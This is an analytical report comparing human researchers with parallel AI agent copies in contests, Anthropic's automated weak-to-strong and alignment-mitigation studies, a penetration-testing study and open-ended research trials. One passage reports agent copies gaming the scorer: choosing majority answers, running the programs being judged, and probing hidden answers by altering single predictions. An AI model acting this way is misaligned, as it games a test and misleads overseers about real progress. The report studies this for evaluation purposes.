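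Some informal tests also choose among attempts after grading them. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026) took each model's best score on each problem over several attempts, but quoted the price of its single best run. A model with a 60% chance of solving each of six problems solves 3.6 on average in one attempt, but 5.9 when the best of five attempts at each problem counts. Reporting the 5.9 with the price of one attempt makes the model look better and cheaper than a user would find it.

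### What a medal reveals about one run

A 90% chance of solving a problem can come from one run that succeeds 90% of the time, or from 22 independent runs that each succeed about 10% of the time if a correct answer is always selected when any run finds one. With k such runs, each needs a success rate of 1 − 0.1^(1/k).

The table applies this to a contest with six equally hard problems. In every row, the full system has a 90% chance of solving each problem and therefore an 89% chance of solving at least five. The last column gives the chance of solving at least five with only one run per problem.

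| Runs per problem | Success rate of one run | Chance of solving at least five with one run each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 89% |
| 2 | 68% | 39% |
| 4 | 44% | 6% |
| 22 | 10% | 1 in 19,000 |
| 100 | 2.3% | 1 in 28 million |
| 384 | 0.6% | 1 in 22 billion |

Unless the number of runs is known, the same medal could come from a model that nearly always succeeds or one that nearly always fails. Real problems differ in difficulty and runs are not fully independent, so the last rows are too extreme to describe an actual system. NVIDIA's experiment with 128 and 256 attempts shows that extra runs can add little once a model has solved the problems it is able to solve.

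Even knowing the number of runs isn't enough to work out how often a single run would succeed. NVIDIA's figures for each IMO problem cover points, rounds, tokens and processor time, but not the share of first-round proofs that were correct. If 300 of the 384 proofs of a problem were correct, the other copies were mostly unnecessary, but if only two were, a single run would almost certainly have failed.

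A single-copy entry would also need a rule for using the whole session. On the 30 test problems, attempts by one of NVIDIA's versions averaged about 200,000 tokens each. At 80 tokens a second, an attempt of that length takes about 42 minutes, so one copy could make about six attempts in a 4.5-hour session, or two at each of the three problems. The copy's score would measure what the model can do with the same serial time as a student.

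Companies could learn much of this without a second entry. Before grading, they could pick one first-round attempt at random for each problem and send it to the graders along with the official answer. Across six equally hard problems, a model with a 90% success rate would average 5.4 correct attempts and one with a 10% rate would average 0.6, so six extra scripts would usually be enough to distinguish them.

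## Experiments that set people against parallel copies

Researchers who run their own experiments can report how many AI copies they used, which contest entrants seldom do. Two Anthropic studies from 2026 and a 2025 study of security specialists give enough detail to compare people and AI under several matching rules.

### Two researchers, then nine copies

Anthropic's April 2026 study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), concerned *weak-to-strong supervision*, which means training a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. This is a small-scale stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. On the main dataset, the student had to predict which of two chat replies people preferred.

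The study's measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score here is the student's score when trained on the correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on the correct answers is right 80% of the time, a method that brings the student to 70% has recovered half the gap, or 0.5.

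Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days. Each copy had its own workspace, where it could train models and send predictions to a server that scored them. The copies posted their findings on a shared forum and could download each other's code.

The copies had a head start because Wen and colleagues gave them working code for the earlier methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, describes the copies' work as taking "five further days" and places the human result at hour zero on its chart. However, the full report doesn't describe the copies as continuing from the tuned method that scored 0.23, and each copy began with its own research direction. The human work saved the copies some time, but it is unclear how much.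 A stricter experiment would also have given the two researchers five more days.

The two sides also had different jobs. The researchers tuned known methods to provide a baseline, while the copies were free to invent new ones. This may explain some of the difference between 0.23 and 0.97.

### The April result under each rule

Wen and colleagues report the researchers' time in days. The table counts each of the seven days as an assumed eight hours of work for each of the two researchers, priced at METR's rate of $150 an hour.

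| | Two researchers | Nine copies |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | 0.23 | 0.97 |
| Elapsed time | 7 days | 5 days |
| Total hours | 112 person-hours | 800 agent-hours |
| Hours per worker | 56 | 89 |
| Cost | $16,800, labour only | $18,000, including model training |

The copies scored four times as high as the researchers in two fewer days, but they used about seven times as many working hours. Even if the researchers worked twelve-hour days, for a total of 168 person-hours, the copies used almost five times as many.

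Extra workers account for only part of that difference. Each copy ran for about 89 hours on average, while each researcher worked for 56, so a typical copy also had more serial time. Copies could run overnight, so each had up to 120 hours available over the five days.

The copies did far better on this problem at roughly equal cost. Their $18,000 divided by 112 person-hours is about $161 an hour, close to what a skilled researcher costs. The $18,000 includes the cost of training models, whereas the human figure leaves out whatever computing the researchers used.

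An equal-hours comparison requires the copies' best score after 112 agent-hours, which is about twelve and a half hours into the run if all nine were working. Wen and colleagues chart each copy's progress against the team's total hours but don't state the score at that point. The human researchers would be ahead at 112 hours only if the copies had reached less than a quarter of their final score in the first 14% of their hours.

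Later runs make that look unlikely. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had two teams of twelve copies work for seven days on a different training problem. After one day, which is also 14% of the time, one team had reached 79% of its final score and the other 52%. The same proportions would put the April copies at about 0.77 or 0.51. The analogy is loose because progress can be very uneven. After two hours, one team had reached half its final score and the other a ninth.

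The one-run rule is harder to apply because no copy in the study worked alone. Wen and colleagues describe five of the copies' methods in detail, with scores from 0.62 to 0.93, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky method. But any of the five may have drawn on another copy's findings, and a lone copy with 89 hours might have done worse than all of them.

### Different starting directions

Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine copies a different, deliberately vague direction. They suggested that one use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and that another give some training examples more weight. They also ran a comparison team of nine copies without assigned directions. Its members soon concentrated on a few ideas, and its best score was somewhat below 0.7, a little under three times the human result.

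Nine copies of one model are likely to try the same approach first, so assigning them different starting points makes the group more useful. *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly reports that independent reruns of automated research converged on the same strategies and failed in the same ways. Wen and colleagues ran only one team of each kind, though, so chance may explain part of the difference between the two.

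In the early trials, the copies did worse with more detailed guidance. Their results were worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing, and much worse when they worked from a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. Many of those ideas sounded sensible but failed after the copies had spent time on them.

People proposed the vague directions, and the 800 hours don't include their time. People also chose the problem, built the datasets and wrote the scorer, though Import AI (2026), a newsletter, called proposing directions the only meaningful human role in the research. A full count of hours on the AI side would include the time people spent on work that the two researchers didn't also need.

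### Whether the copies' methods worked elsewhere

The copies could submit predictions as often as they liked, so 0.97 is the highest of many results on the same test data and may be somewhat too high. A fresh dataset is a better test of what they found. Wen and colleagues applied two of the copies' methods, adjusting only the settings, to two new tasks: judging solutions to mathematics problems and judging computer programs.

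| Task | Best method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Coding | 0.47 | Worse than the weak teacher |

The best method's score fell slightly on mathematics and by about half on coding, where it was still twice the researchers' baseline. The second method relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much worse for programs than for mathematics.

Wen and colleagues also tried one method, which had scored 0.78 on the chat data, on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by only half a point, which could be due to chance. The 800 agent-hours therefore produced a near-perfect score on a small problem but no demonstrated improvement to a model in actual use. This trial doesn't rule out a useful gain, because they tested only one method and suspect that they drew out the model's existing preferences too crudely.

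Some copies tried to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to pick it, which made the teacher unnecessary. In coding, one ran the programs to see whether they worked. Copies also discovered hidden answers by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours.

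### Twenty-eight researchers with one attempt each

Anthropic's August 2026 study had far more people, but they worked under much tighter conditions than the AI. The task was to reduce bad behaviour in small language models by training them further. Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied ten kinds, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

For each behaviour, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until they stopped improving. Each copy proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, received a score and tried again. The copies shared their results and code. In a typical run they tested more than 150 methods.

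The human participants were 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours and had up to eight hours for each. AI assistants could help them find papers and write up their ideas, but the ideas had to be their own. Chen, Wen and Kirchner then implemented each proposal and trained the model three times with it. The researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas. Another version of the paper, more cautiously titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, calls the human methods "one-shot" in its abstract.

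The scoring made a single attempt especially risky. Each behaviour had three to five tests, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the improvements on them. A method that closed 60% of the gap to a perfect score on two tests but none of it on a third would therefore score zero. A copy that saw this result could fix the weak part in its next attempt, while a person's score stayed at zero. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

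### Comparing averages with bests

Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap on deception, while six researchers closed 20%. It also reports that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. These figures are compatible because they come from different comparisons.

The 85% and the 20% measure the same quantity, but the 85% averages only the best method from each of several AI runs, while the 20% averages individual human proposals, including the poor ones. A chart in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's paper labels the two bars as the average best AI idea and the average human idea.

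The published figures allow a rough estimate of the best human proposal. In the run the paper describes in detail, Claude's best method closed 82% of the gap. If "20% better" is a ratio, the best human proposal closed about 68%. If it means 20 percentage points, the figure is 62%. Either way, one person came fairly close to Claude. If each of the six people made one proposal, the other five must have averaged only about 10% to 12% for the overall average to be 20%.

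A large difference of this kind can appear even when neither side has better ideas. Suppose people's and Claude's proposals both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 25.

| What is compared | People | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal from each side | 20 | 20 |
| Best of six from each side | 52 | 52 |
| Average human proposal, best of 150 from Claude | 20 | 86 |

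The last row looks much like the published result, even though both sides in the example are equally good at proposing methods. The example is too simple to explain the study, because real scores can't fall below zero and Claude's later methods built on its earlier ones. But it shows that 85% against 20% isn't enough to establish that Claude's typical idea is better than a person's.

Claude's figure is also the highest of about 150 noisy scores, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge. They checked some methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds difficult conversations with another and rates its behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The winning method lowered the deception rating from the untrained model's 7.5 to 5.7, and a method from the middle of the rankings lowered it to 5.4. The gap between the two methods is within the margin of error, so choosing the top scorer made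 no measurable difference on this separate test.

### The August study in hours and money

Five copies working for 48 hours use 240 agent-hours, which is the AI limit for one behaviour and also the limit for all 30 human ideas combined. Across the seven behaviours both sides worked on, the AI side could therefore use seven times as many total hours as the people.

On average, the copies of Claude passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours, less than the eight hours each person had. But this average includes three behaviours for which no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. On the other four, the copies took an average of 8.6 hours. If an experimenter had stopped both sides after eight hours of clock time, the copies would probably have been ahead on some of these four and behind on others.

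Five copies running for 6.4 hours used 32 agent-hours. The human total should include the ideas that lost, because nobody knew in advance which would be best. Thirty ideas over seven behaviours is about four per behaviour, or up to 34 person-hours at a maximum of eight hours per idea. The copies therefore matched the best human idea in about as many hours as people had used to produce it. On the four behaviours with stronger human competition, the copies needed about 43 agent-hours.

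Even with equal hours, the conditions would still have been unequal. If the deception run lasted the full 48 hours, then at its average pace the copies would have tested about 22 methods in their first 6.4 hours, whereas the people had tested none. A fairer comparison would use only each copy's first method, proposed before any scores came back, or let the people test and revise their ideas on the same hardware. Anthropic doesn't treat the result as a direct comparison and suggests instead that Claude could find promising methods for people to refine.

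Claude's advantage is clearer under the money rule. Chen, Wen and Kirchner estimate that running a copy costs about $4 an hour, and they paid the human researchers $150 an hour. A full run of 240 agent-hours therefore costs about $960, while a single human idea could cost up to $1,200. The $4 excludes graphics processors, and 163 methods at half an hour each would add about 80 hours of processor time. But repeatedly testing human ideas would also require processors.

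Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that 30 runs that began with one of the researchers' ideas performed about as well as 30 that didn't. They also ran seven teams of five copies, giving each copy in a team a different human idea. These teams explored more widely at first, but that variety was gone after about 20 methods, and the teams with no human ideas finished slightly ahead. This weakens the April study's case for assigning directions, which rested on a single pair of teams. The August copies ran on a newer model and worked on a different problem, so assigning directions may still help elsewhere.

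### Ten security professionals and a team of agents

Penetration testers attack a computer network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had ten of them search a university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers asked each tester to work for at least ten hours, and the testers had access to the network for four days.

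The AI side included ARTEMIS, a system in which a supervising agent starts sub-agents to follow up on anything promising. It ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted. Each weakness earned points based on how serious it was and how hard it was to find and exploit. The table shows four of the 15 ranked entrants.

| Entrant | Rank | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 111.4 | $2,000 fee |
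| ARTEMIS with a mixture of models | 2 | 95.2 | $59 an hour |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 7 | 53.2 | $18 an hour |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 11 | 38.6 | Not reported |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals, but it was closer to a small team than to one worker. ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once and 2.82 on average. If that average held throughout, ten hours of work by the sub-agents and their supervisor came to about 38 agent-hours, nearly four times the hours one professional worked.

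Four average participants would have reported about 28 valid weaknesses in total, counting duplicates, while the better version of ARTEMIS reported nine. The ten professionals together found 49 different weaknesses. ARTEMIS therefore did very well against individuals working the same number of hours, but these figures give no reason to think it would beat a team of people working the same total hours.

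Running sub-agents in parallel helped ARTEMIS. One professional noted a vulnerable server that other participants later reported, but never went back to it. ARTEMIS would start a sub-agent on such a target immediately and continue its search.

Lin and colleagues also matched the professionals' working time with the agents' elapsed time. A professional could spread ten hours of active work over four days, perhaps thinking about the problem or leaving a scan to run in between, whereas ARTEMIS worked for ten hours in a row. The AI result would therefore have been ready days earlier.

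The widely quoted price of $18 an hour is for the version that finished seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues give for a professional penetration tester. However, participants received a flat $2,000, or about $200 an hour for ten hours' work. The second-placed version could have run for about 34 hours for that fee. An experimenter who matched the two sides by money would have to choose between the professionals' usual pay and what the study paid them.

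Codex, using the same GPT-5 model as ARTEMIS, stopped in under 20 minutes but achieved 73% of the score that ARTEMIS reached in ten hours. Its score per hour was far higher, but it left more than nine and a half hours unused, and repeated short runs might have found the same easy weaknesses again.

All these models date from 2025, and each version of ARTEMIS had only one scored run. A repeat with current agents could change the ranking considerably. The professionals also had less time than usual, since most penetration tests last one to two weeks.

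### Research without an automatic scorer

In both Anthropic studies, a copy could find out within hours whether an idea had worked. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without such quick feedback in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent using Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as in the August study. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and graphics processors for experiments to produce a paper. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

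The graders rejected both papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had written all the necessary code without help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't support. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have influenced their marks, though Kirgis and colleagues describe the faults as unambiguous. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had nearly all the same problems.

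The original researchers had spent months on their papers, so this was far from an equal-time comparison and doesn't show what the researchers would have produced in six days. But both agents finished with hours left and less than half of the $3,000 spent, having abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours.

More copies would have produced more papers, and someone would have had to choose among them. AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human graders later found, and they never accepted a draft in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and keeping the same approach. A reviewer like this could keep a user from accepting a bad paper, but the user would still not have a good one if twenty copies all made the same early choices.
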